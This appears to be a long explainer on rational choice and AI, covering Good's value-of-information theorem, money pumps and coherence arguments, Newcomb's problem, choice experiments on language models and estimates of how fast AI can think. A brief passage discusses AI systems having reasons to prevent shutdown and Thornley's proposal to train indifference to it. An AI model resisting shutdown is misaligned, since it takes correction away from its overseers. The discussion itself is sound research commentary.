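An accurate forecast is useful to an agent only if it leads to a better choice. The standard argument that it does comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who proved in 1967 that, under certain conditions, free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Janina Hosiasson.

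### What information is worth

Suppose you can take either $4 for certain or a gamble that pays $10 or nothing at even odds, and every dollar is worth as much to you as the last. The gamble has an expected utility of 5, so you take it. If someone tells you the result before you choose, half the time you hear that the gamble pays and take the $10, and the other half you take the $4. Your average rises from 5 to 7, so the information is worth $2 to you.

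Good's theorem generalises this. If a question has possible answers E₁, E₂ and so on, and you can choose among several acts a, then

$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_a EU(a\mid E_k)\;\ge\;\max_a \sum_k P(E_k)\,EU(a\mid E_k)$$

The left side is the value of choosing after you hear the answer, and the right side is the value of choosing before. The left side can't be smaller, because once you hear the answer, you can always ignore it and do what you would have done anyway.

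Most information is less reliable than that. If a tip is right 80% of the time, the gamble is worth $8 after a favourable tip, so you take it, and $2 after an unfavourable one, so you take the $4 instead. On average you get $6. If the tip is right only 55% of the time, the gamble is still worth $4.50 after an unfavourable tip, so you take it whatever you hear, and the tip is worth nothing. In this choice, a tip has to be right more than 60% of the time to have any value. A forecaster who improved from 52% to 58% would have better beliefs but make the same choices. Similarly, the biased students in the bingo-cage experiments usually picked the same cage as a perfect Bayesian would.

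The theorem also measures value by the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose you trust the 55% tip as if it were right 80% of the time. You then take the $4 after every unfavourable tip, even though the gamble is still worth $4.50. Your average falls to $4.75, below the $5 you would have had without the tip. Free information can therefore hurt someone who overrates it, so its usefulness depends partly on good calibration.

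Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's result to evidence that is itself uncertain, such as a glimpse of something in bad light. But *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* argues that the result does not always hold, because its proof depends on assumptions that can fail. One is that looking at something does not change it, which can fail when a general sends out scouts, since they may alert the enemy.

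Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem also fails for agents with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible theories of how such agents should choose. For example, suppose the gamble pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads, and you have no idea whether a certain stranger owns a cat, so your probability for that is anything from 0% to 100%. Someone offers to tell you whether "the coin landed heads" and "the stranger owns a cat" are either both true or both false. If they say yes, heads is now exactly as likely as the stranger owning a cat. If they say no, heads is as likely as the stranger not owning one. Either way, your probability for heads goes from exactly 50% to anything from 0% to 100%. If you are cautious and judge by the worst case, you now take the $4. Before the answer you would have taken the gamble, which was worth $5, so you would pay not to hear the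 answer.

### Draining money from an inconsistent chooser

To choose well, an agent also has to combine its beliefs and its desires consistently. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem from the 1940s uses four axioms about preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any set of outcomes with probabilities:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
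- **Transitivity:** if it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, it likes L at least as much as N.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- **Independence:** mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them it prefers.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The agent chooses as if it were calculating expected utilities, but it doesn't have to calculate them.

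The usual argument for obeying the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent willingly makes until its money is gone. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday in Rome to one in Paris, Paris to Vienna, and Vienna to Rome, and will always pay $1 to exchange a ticket for one it prefers. It starts with a ticket to Vienna and $100.

1. It pays $1 to exchange Vienna for Paris, and has $99.
2. It pays $1 to exchange Paris for Rome, and has $98.
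3. It pays $1 to exchange Rome for Vienna, and has $97.

It now has the ticket it started with and $3 less, and it is ready to go round again.

Few people have preferences as silly as these, but many violate independence. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices. In the first, you can have $1 million for certain, or a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, you can have an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. But the choices differ only in an 89% chance of $1 million, which both options include in the first and neither includes in the second.

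This pattern can cost money too. Suppose an agent with these preferences holds a ticket that pays $1 million if a number drawn from 1 to 100 is 11 or below. It pays $1 to swap this for a ticket that pays $5 million on ten of those eleven numbers. Then it learns that the number is 11 or below. If it would now rather have a certain $1 million than a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million, as its other choice suggests, it pays another $1 to swap back. Whatever number is drawn, it ends up $1 or $2 worse off than if it had kept the original ticket.

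Steve Omohundro applied this reasoning to machines in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). An agent with inconsistent preferences sometimes gives up things it wants for nothing. A capable AI that can modify itself would notice these losses and want to stop them, whatever its goals, so it would repair its preferences until it behaved like an expected-utility maximiser. Yudkowsky and Soares's fox, which leaps for grapes and then won't pay a small amount to have them fetched, shows the same kind of waste.

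### Whether capable machines must become consistent

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed this argument in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). He argues that an agent with incomplete preferences need never end up with less than it could have had, even though it isn't an expected-utility maximiser.

Suppose you can't rank a career as a doctor against a career as a painter. You aren't exactly indifferent, because then an extra $1,000 a year for the doctor would make you prefer that career, and it doesn't. This seems to leave you open to a money pump. You have the doctor's job with the extra $1,000, and you swap it for the painter's job, since you don't prefer either. Then, for the same reason, you swap the painter's job for the doctor's job without the extra $1,000, which leaves you $1,000 a year worse off than when you started.

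Thornley's solution is never to take an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Once you have given up the doctor's job with the extra money, you refuse the doctor's job without it. You never have to act against a preference to follow this rule, since you don't prefer that job to painting. But you do have to remember what you turned down.

Decision theorists also take incomplete preferences seriously. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, notes that the philosopher Isaac Levi accounted for the Allais choices by allowing some options to be incomparable, while keeping the independence axiom. So even when people's choices clearly conflict with expected utility, we can't always tell which axiom they have broken.

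John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in 2023 that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them. They treat such an agent as a committee whose members can each veto a change. Suppose the members are Ann and Bob, and the next offer is equally likely to give Ann 10 and take 1 from Bob, or to give Bob 10 and take 1 from Ann. The loser vetoes it either way, so both get nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain 4.5. Once they have agreed to weigh Ann's gains against Bob's losses, the committee can rank options it couldn't rank before.

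This is a good reason for a committee to make a deal. But a trained network with incomplete preferences may not contain anything like Ann and Bob, or be able to bind itself to a deal. I expect the pressure towards completeness to exist but act slowly, and to be weakest for choices that come up rarely. A designer might also want to resist that pressure. Thornley has proposed training AI systems to have no preference between being shut down early and late, so that they have no reason to prevent shutdown.

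The philosopher Adam Bales argued in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that the case for modelling advanced AI as an expected-utility maximiser also fails for other reasons. An inconsistent agent would lose money to a money pump only if someone offered it the right trades in the right order, which may never happen. A machine can avoid exploitation by being consistent in the situations it actually meets. Checking every preference for hidden conflicts also takes time, which may be worth more than the occasional $3 it would save.

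In one sense, the theorems also rule out no behaviour. As the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018, a robot that twitches forever maximises a utility function that gives 1 to histories in which it twitches and 0 to all others. Nobody could predict the twitching, or anything else, just from knowing that the robot maximises some utility function.

The argument has more force when we know something about what the agent wants. Yudkowsky gives the example of a hospital that spends $1 million to save one life in one ward but refuses to spend $100,000 to save a life in another. By moving the million, it could save ten people instead of one. The hospital is wasting lives even though nobody is exploiting its inconsistency. To stop, it has to put roughly the same price on a life in every ward, which amounts to having a consistent utility function over lives and money. A machine that pursues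 a measurable goal with limited resources faces the same pressure every day, and developers who train it on results will tend to reward it for wasting less.

However consistent a machine becomes, its goals may still be bad, because the axioms don't restrict what its utility function values. For example, a poisoner's choices can be as consistent as a doctor's.

### Newcomb's problem

Even when an agent's beliefs and goals are fixed, experts can disagree about which choice is better. The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known example, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You face an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1 million or nothing. You may take only the closed box or both. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted you would take both.

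If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box get an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while people who take both get an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Evidential decision theory, which weights each outcome by its probability given your choice, therefore recommends taking one box. It does so even if the predictor is right only 50.1% of the time.

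Causal decision theory judges an act only by what it causes. The million is already in the box or it isn't, and nothing you do now can change that. Taking both boxes therefore leaves you $1,000 better off either way, with $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't.

In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 39% favoured taking two boxes and 31% favoured taking one. Yudkowsky and Soares have defended a third theory, under which you should choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever it runs, including inside the predictor. This theory also recommends taking one box.

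Evidential and causal theorists even disagree about whether free information can be worth paying to avoid. Suppose you can look into the closed box before you choose. An evidential theorist who has seen what is inside has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind, so he takes both boxes. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the closed box empty. The evidential theorist therefore expects $11,000 if he looks and $990,000 if he doesn't, and would pay up to $979,000 not to look. A causal theorist takes both boxes whether or not she looks, so she gains nothing by looking but wouldn't pay to avoid it.

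Machines may face decision problems involving a reliable predictor more often than people do, because anyone with a copy of a program can run it in advance to see what it will do, while reliable predictors of people are rare. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues reported in 2024 that more capable language models did better on questions about such problems when the questions had agreed answers, and that their answers also leaned more towards evidential decision theory. Whether that lean is an improvement depends on which decision theory is right.

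### The difficulty of planning ahead

An agent that has settled all of this still has to find the best plan, and a plan with many steps can be much harder to find than the best single action. The difficulty depends largely on what the agent can observe.

A warehouse robot might have ten possible actions at each of 20 steps and always be able to identify which of 1,000 situations it is in. There are 10^20 sequences of actions, but the robot can find the best choices without trying them all, by working out the best last action in every situation, then using those results to find the best second-to-last action, and so on. That takes about 200 million multiplications, which a computer can do in about a second.

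If the robot can't see its situation and gets only one of two sensor readings after each action, its best action may depend on every reading so far, so a full plan has to cover about a million sequences of readings. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best plan in problems of this kind is PSPACE-hard, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in NP and probably harder. The easier version, in which the robot can see its situation, also becomes hard when situations are combinations of facts, because 30 yes-or-no facts make about a billion situations.

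As with Bayesian inference, these results concern the worst cases, and good methods can exploit the structure of a particular problem. Chess programs play far better than any human while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible games. But a more accurate forecaster isn't automatically a better planner, since finding a good plan is a separate problem. The difficulty of planning also limits Omohundro's self-repairing machine, which can't check all its preferences about long-range plans if it can't list the plans.

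### Classic choice experiments on language models

Several groups have tested how consistently language models choose. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models released between 2022 and 2024 on 16 questions from psychology, six about preferences and ten about beliefs. They asked each question 100 times.

One of the preference questions comes from Kahneman and Tversky. In one version, you have been given $1,000 and can either take another $500 or take an even chance of another $1,000. In the other, you have been given $2,000 and must either lose $500 or take an even chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer the same choice between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount when the choice is described as a gain and gamble when it is described as a loss. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did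 the same in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B always took the certain amount in both versions.

The results below are for each family's largest current model at the time. A question counts if the model gave that kind of answer significantly more than half the time.

| Model | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like error | Beliefs: rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
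| Claude 3 Opus | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 10 of 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 10 |

Newer models were about 41 percentage points more likely than older ones to give a rational answer to a belief question, but 23 points less likely to give one to a preference question. Large models differed from small ones in the same way, by 24 and 33 points. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback made the models' preferences more human, while more data and computation helped them answer belief questions correctly.

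Telling the models to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers to preference questions by only about four percentage points. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with advice to avoid those mistakes, lowered that share by about 29 points on the three questions where the researchers tried it.

With only six preference questions, one or two can have a large effect on the result, and the scoring is debatable. Someone who values every dollar equally is indifferent between the $1,500 and the gamble, and can pick either without breaking an axiom. But that doesn't explain why three models switched in the same direction every time. The required format is a more serious limitation, because it put the choice before the explanation and left the models no room to reason before they chose. When a model described its own reasoning as analytical,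 its answers to preference questions were about 40 points more likely to be rational.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested the effect of reasoning more directly, with small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. They wrote a test for each of the four axioms. For completeness, they asked each question twice with the options in a different order and counted a changed answer as a failure. For transitivity, they looked for cycles among three options. For continuity, they offered $20 for certain against a lottery between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in five-point steps. A consistent chooser switches to the lottery once and doesn't switch back. For independence, they added the same extra lottery to both options and checked whether the preference reversed.

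Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't, across families and sizes. In simple gambles, the choices of models that didn't reason often hardly depended on which option was worth more on average. When the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoned, it switched sharply from taking the certain amount to taking the gamble at about the point where the gamble became worth more on average. It also treated a 30% chance as about 30% and showed little of the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

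These tests are fairly easy, however. One sample question only requires noticing that $30 is more than $20. In the continuity and independence tests, the model was also instructed to maximise its money, so these tests measure whether it can pursue a given goal, not whether it has stable preferences of its own. The completeness test counts an answer of "incomparable" as a failure, which Thornley would dispute.

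Reasoning didn't remove every oddity from Qwen3's choices. The model strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones, and it set a lower price for selling an object than for buying it, the opposite of the usual human bias. The smaller version also accepted less compensation for long delays than for short ones. The larger version was asked to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. It calculated that the two would be equal only if money earned 5% a day, wrote that this wasn't realistic, and still answered "Indifferent". When Tak and colleagues told the smaller version to act as if it were afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. Its written reasoning used the fear as a premise, which shows how a model that reasons well can follow a bad instruction more consistently.

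### From beliefs to actions in games

A model that chooses badly may have poor beliefs, or it may fail to act on good ones. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) separated these possibilities by having Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play games with hidden information. One was a repeated game in which each player picks A or B and the opponent picks A with a fixed, unknown probability. The others were The Chameleon, a word game in which one player doesn't know the secret word and tries to hide it, and a simplified form of poker.

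The researchers measured the models' beliefs by asking the models directly and by training probes. Probes are simple formulas that estimate a hidden fact, such as the opponent's card, from the numbers inside the network just before the model chooses. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five comparisons, so the networks contained information missing from those answers.

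The models also made poor use of that information. In the repeated game, anyone who knows how often the opponent picks A can calculate which reply earns more on average. A player who did this with the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model in about 95% of games. Llama got only 34.4% of the way from random play to the best possible play, and using the probe's estimate would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap. The models would also have earned more by acting on their own stated beliefs.

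Sobotka and colleagues then altered the models' internal numbers to make them represent a different opponent. In the repeated game, this moved the models' choices in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, against 50% by chance. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt changed the choices much more, but didn't reliably raise the payoffs.

The word "belief" may overstate what the repeated game requires. A simple formula using only the visible history of moves estimated the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probe did, because the estimate is close to a count of As and Bs. The models' poor play is more striking because they could have improved it by counting. But the prompt told them to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't count in writing. They might do much better if they could reason first, as other models did on ProteinWorld and in the axiom tests.

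### Whether more capable models choose more consistently

The answer depends on what researchers count as consistency. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether a single utility function could explain the answers. A single function fit the answers of larger models better. Larger models also had fewer cycles in their preferences and valued gambles closer to their expected utility. By this measure, and by the axiom tests with reasoning switched on, greater capability goes with more consistent choices.

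Some of the preferences were unattractive. The same method implied that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries several times as highly as lives in others. The models had to pick one outcome from each pair, so the method couldn't show whether any of their preferences were incomplete.

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that larger models are more rational overall, on a benchmark covering six fields from psychology to game theory. But the benchmark mixes choices with questionnaires, including one on how much the respondent enjoys thinking, so a higher overall score doesn't necessarily mean better decisions.

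The results from Bini and colleagues' preference questions suggest the opposite, but only for models from before reasoning modes were common. The questions also test whether a model recognizes that two differently worded choices are the same, which is harder than avoiding cycles. A model could rank a thousand outcomes without a cycle and still choose differently when a gain is described as a smaller loss. Repeating the questions with the strongest models of 2026, with and without reasoning, would show how much of the problem remains.

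Helzner proposes a graded measure to replace the verdict "rational" or "irrational". It assumes that an agent picks option i, whose expected utility is ηᵢ, with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{\alpha\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha\eta_j}}$$

At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows it comes closer to always taking the best option. If two options have expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.5, an agent with α = 10 picks the better one 73% of the time, and one with α = 50 picks it more than 99% of the time. The measure doesn't require known correct answers, which is useful where experts disagree or where a good decision can turn out badly by chance.

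Helzner tried it on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by having them sort insurance claims and bet on draws from urns. He varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and found that this affected α in two of the four combinations of model and task. He doesn't claim that the results rank the two models.

His simulations also show that choices can reveal little about the reasons for them. With realistic amounts of data, the method recovered α well but could barely separate an agent's beliefs from its utilities. A model that declines to investigate a suspicious claim may think fraud is unlikely or may not care much about fraud, and the choice looks the same either way.

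## What it means to think faster

The speed claim is about a machine that thinks as well as a person, but faster. The speedup factor is how many times faster than a human the machine does the same thinking. Estimates of this factor range from about ten to ten million, mostly because people measure different things.

### Fast components and slow thoughts

The highest estimates compare parts of computers with parts of brains. In a passage from *Superintelligence* that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom says that neurons send at most about 200 signals per second (200 Hz), while a modern microprocessor performs about 2 billion steps per second (2 GHz), ten million times as many. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres per second, while light, which can carry signals between processors, travels about 2.5 million times as fast.

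Neither ratio measures how much faster a computer can think, because one firing of a neuron and one step of a processor do different amounts of work. A neuron combines signals from thousands of others, and billions of neurons do this at once. Bostrom notes that anything the brain does in under a second can't involve much more than a hundred steps in a row. You can recognise a friend's face in half a second, so your brain must do it in very few steps, each involving a vast number of neurons.

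Language models lose most of the advantage of fast components. A 2 GHz chip writing 50 tokens per second (a token is a word or part of a word) goes through 40 million clock cycles per token. It spends much of that time moving data, because for each token it has to read the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, from memory. If a model uses 100 gigabytes of weights per token and its hardware reads 5 terabytes per second, it can't write more than 50 tokens per second for one user, however fast the processor is.

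Yudkowsky and Soares make some allowance for this in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. They compare transistors that switch billions of times per second with neurons that fire about a hundred times, and suppose that it takes a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one neural operation. Dividing a billion by a hundred gives ten million, and dividing that by a thousand gives the 10,000-fold speedup they claim. But the thousand is a guess, and although a well-designed machine might reach that speed, no existing system thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person.

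### From tokens to thoughts

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, writes about 45 tokens per second at its highest reasoning setting, according to the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis has also published a figure of 54. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 writes up to 30% faster than the version before it.

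Special hardware can run models much faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, 14 times the standard speed, on chips from Cerebras. These chips put memory and processors on one very large piece of silicon, which shortens the data transfers that slow other hardware down. A smaller coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, was already generating more than 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras chips in February 2026, according to Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*.

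People speak at about 150 words per minute and read silently at about 240. An English token averages about three quarters of a word. The only figure for thinking itself is a rough guess. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests 100 tokens per minute and tells readers to consider their inner monologue.

| Model | Tokens per second | Relative to speech | Relative to reading | Relative to Aschenbrenner's guess for thought |
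|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, highest setting | 45 | 14× | 8× | 27× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 16× | 10× | 32× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 225× | 140× | 450× |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 | 300× | 190× | 600× |

The Ultrafast figures are OpenAI's maximums. Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* notes that the company did not explain in detail how it got them. It adds that users also wait for the model to process their input and for any tools it calls.

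A bigger problem is that people and models use different numbers of words for the same thought. In the American mathematics competition AIME, contestants have an average of 12 minutes per problem. If a model writes 20,000 tokens before answering one, it takes over seven minutes at 45 tokens per second. That is less than twice as fast as the contestant, who may have written half a page. At 750 tokens per second, the model takes 27 seconds. GPT-6 Astra (Max) averages 19.2 minutes per task on the varied and often difficult tasks in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

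Comparing times for whole tasks is therefore better. The Preseen forecaster's estimate of half an hour for a week of his research is a speedup of about 80 if his week has 40 working hours. Larger figures are harder to interpret. Infobae's *Anthropic lanzó Claude Fable 5.2, una IA más rápida* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 produced a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard began a project with a similar aim in 2024, with five years of funding. But the model may have learned from his team's published work, and many copies may have shared the job, so the ratio between five years and 30 hours doesn't measure how fast one mind thinks.

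### A millennium in a working day

Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom's best-known illustration of speed, which uses a whole brain emulation (a computer simulation of a particular person's brain). At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

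The arithmetic is right. A thousand years contain about 8.77 million hours, so an emulation running a million times faster than a person would get through them in 8.77 hours. That estimate is conservative, because people don't work around the clock. At 2,000 working hours per year, the emulation would do a millennium of human work in two hours. The figure for reading a book is also right, since ten hours of reading would take 3.6 seconds at ten thousand times human speed.

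Bostrom also imagines the fast mind watching a friend's teacup fall for "several hours". A cup dropped from one metre hits the floor after about 0.45 seconds, which at 10,000 times human speed would feel like an hour and a quarter. That is shorter than Bostrom says, but still enough time to order a replacement and read a paper, as he suggests.

Nobody has built such an emulation. For comparison, a language model that really thought 450 times as fast as a person would fit 3,600 hours of thought, or nearly two working years, into an eight-hour day.

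### How small a fast mind has to be

Physics allows much faster components than today's. Sandberg reports in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that molecules start to break apart if they change state more than about 10^15 times per second. Computers made of ordinary matter could therefore, in principle, switch about 100,000 times faster than they do now. The theoretical maximum for a one-kilogram computer is about 5 × 10^50 operations per second, although its matter would then resemble a small piece of the Big Bang.

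Engineers have made little progress towards these limits since the mid-2000s. Processor clocks have barely sped up, mainly because faster ones produce too much heat, so manufacturers have added more processors instead. Sotala warned in 2012 that if this continued, a computer with far more processing power than a brain might still be unable to think faster on tasks that can't be split into parts and worked on at the same time.

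Communication is already close to its limit, the speed of light. Bostrom calculated that an electronic mind could be as large as a dwarf planet and still send a signal between any two of its parts and get a reply within 10 milliseconds. A biological brain would have to fit into about a tenth of a cubic metre to do the same. But a mind a million times as fast would need the reply within 10 billionths of a second to keep the delay the same relative to its thinking. In that time, a signal in optical fibre can cross about one metre and return, so the whole mind would have to fit into a space about a metre wide. If half of it were in London and half in Sydney, each message between them would take nearly a day of the mind's own time.

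For a faster mind, the outside world also becomes slow and hard to see. A camera that takes pictures a thousand times as often collects a thousandth of the light for each one, so the pictures are noisier. For a mind running at a million times human speed, a robot arm's half-second movement would last almost six days. At 1,000 times human speed, a ten-minute conversation with a person would last about a week, and Sandberg notes that the slowest participant sets the pace of any interaction. A fast mind might therefore prefer to work in simulations or with very small machines.

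Speed is most useful when it allows a decision to be made before a deadline. An airbag system has 15 to 30 milliseconds after a crash to determine whether to inflate the bag. Electronics could do this by the early 1970s, and later speedups have mostly been used to make the decision more sophisticated. OpenAI uses its Ultrafast service to investigate computer failures, where engineers want to test one explanation and move on to the next while the failure is still happening, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports. But as Sandberg says, someone who decides before enough information has arrived accepts a higher risk of being wrong, and faster computation doesn't make the information arrive sooner.

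### One fast mind or a thousand copies

A computer can run a model faster (serial speed) or run many copies of it at once (parallel copies). One mind at 1,000 times human speed and 1,000 minds at human speed do the same total amount of thinking per day, but with different results. If a doctoral thesis takes four years at human speed, the fast mind finishes it in a day and a half. The 1,000 slower minds can finish 1,000 theses in four years, but they can finish one thesis sooner only if they can divide up the work.

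Some tasks divide well. Sandberg gives the example of adding a long list of numbers. With enough processors, a thousand numbers take only ten rounds, because each round adds them in pairs and halves the length of the list. Predicting the orbits of three bodies that attract each other doesn't divide up in the same way, because each step of the calculation needs the result of the step before. Most research is a mixture. Amdahl's law, which Sotala quotes, gives the speedup from n processors when a fraction f of a task can run in parallel:

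$$\text{speedup}=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/n}$$

If 95% of a project can run in parallel, 1,000 copies finish it about 20 times as fast as one copy, and a million copies are hardly any faster. But the million copies can take on a bigger project in the same time, since the part that can run in parallel often grows with the size of the project while the serial part doesn't.

Copies also have to communicate, and they duplicate each other's work. Economists sometimes represent this by assuming that research output grows as N^λ, where N is the number of researchers and λ is below 1. A thousand copies would then produce about 32 times as much as one if λ is 0.5, and about 178 times as much if λ is 0.75. Identical copies may do worse than the same number of people, because they tend to have the same ideas. A single mind running 1,000 times faster avoids this loss, since it knows what it has already tried.

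A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* gave a much gloomier estimate. The commenter counted significant advances in science and technology on four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. Total output would then have stayed flat, as if λ were zero. Another reader replied that scientists run out of easy problems. He had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and found that each publishable experiment was much harder than the last. He also asked whether science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. If harder problems explain the decline, extra researchers could still be useful at any given time, so we can't determine λ from the historical counts.

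*Superintelligence 5* argues that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, by doing the parts one after another. Even where a group benefits from varied knowledge and approaches, a fast mind could switch between approaches too. The argument works best for pure thought, because one very fast nurse still can't sit with a thousand patients at once. Members of a group can also notice each other's mistakes, whereas a lone fast thinker might spend a subjective century on a bad assumption.

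In his essay, Aschenbrenner estimated how much faster AI could run if developers ran fewer copies. He expected the computers available by 2027 to do as much thinking as 100 million human researchers. He wrote that reducing the number of copies to a million could raise their speed from about 5 times human speed to about 100 times. He relied on an estimate by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt that one copy running k² times as fast can replace k³ copies. With k = 5, one copy running 25 times as fast replaces 125 copies, so the total amount of thinking falls to a fifth.

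By that rule, a million copies looks too high. If the computers do as much thinking as 100 million people and each copy runs at 5 times human speed, there are 20 million copies. Making each copy 25 times faster, or 125 times human speed, divides the number of copies by 125, leaving 160,000.

The trade can still increase research output. Suppose output is proportional to speed times the square root of the number of copies. The 20 million copies then produce 5 × √20,000,000, or about 22,000, times as much as one researcher working at human speed, while the 160,000 faster copies produce 125 × √160,000, or 50,000, times as much. Output more than doubles even though the total amount of thinking falls by 80%. If output instead scales with the number of copies raised to the power λ, the trade multiplies output by k^(2 − 3λ), so it increases output only if λ is below two thirds.

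Companies now sell a version of this trade. Claude Fable 5.2 has an optional mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price per token. Steinhardt's rule implies that a 2.5-fold speedup should multiply the cost per token by √2.5, or about 1.6. The price charged for a token may differ from the cost of producing it, but the two figures are close enough to suggest that the rule is a reasonable guide for small speedups, though nobody has shown that it holds for a hundredfold speedup.

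### What extra thinking time buys

A speedup of a thousand doesn't make answers a thousand times as good. Chess shows why. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so a program that examined every possibility would need 35 times as much computation to look one move further ahead. Running 1,000 times as fast would gain it less than two moves. The standard method for skipping hopeless lines reduces the 35 options to the equivalent of about six at best, and the gain is then nearly four moves. In problems of this kind, each doubling of speed adds roughly the same amount, so performance after a speedup of S is

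$$\text{performance}\approx a+b\log_2 S$$

where a is the starting level and b is the gain per doubling.

Faster thinking can produce a very large advantage in a contest even when its returns are logarithmic. People who test chess programs have typically found that each doubling of thinking time adds about 50 to 70 rating points, and less when the programs already have a lot of time. A 60-point advantage means scoring about 58% against an otherwise equal opponent. A thousandfold speedup is about ten doublings, which would add 600 points if the gains held up all the way, enough to score about 97%.

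Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon studied Garry Kasparov's chess matches against four to eight strong masters at once, which left him a quarter to an eighth of his usual time per move. They reported in 1996 that he played only about 100 rating points below his normal strength, or roughly 35 to 50 points for each halving of his time. They concluded that he relied mainly on recognising patterns rather than calculating ahead. Jerad Moxley and colleagues found in 2012 that both experts and weaker players improved on their first idea for a move when they thought for several minutes, so deliberation helps even players with good intuitions.

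In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso studied Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration as well as chess. They attributed between 49% and 94% of the progress in these fields to computing power. Steady improvement in each field required exponentially more computing power. This matches the pattern in chess, though the effect of computing is hard to separate from that of better methods because both improved over the same decades.

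Language models also give better answers when they think for longer. In 2024, OpenAI reported that the accuracy of its first reasoning model, o1, on AIME math problems rose roughly with the logarithm of computation. GPT-4o, which didn't reason at length, had solved 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a trained scoring program raised it to 93%. The jump from 12% to 74% partly reflects new training, while the later gains came from running more attempts in parallel.

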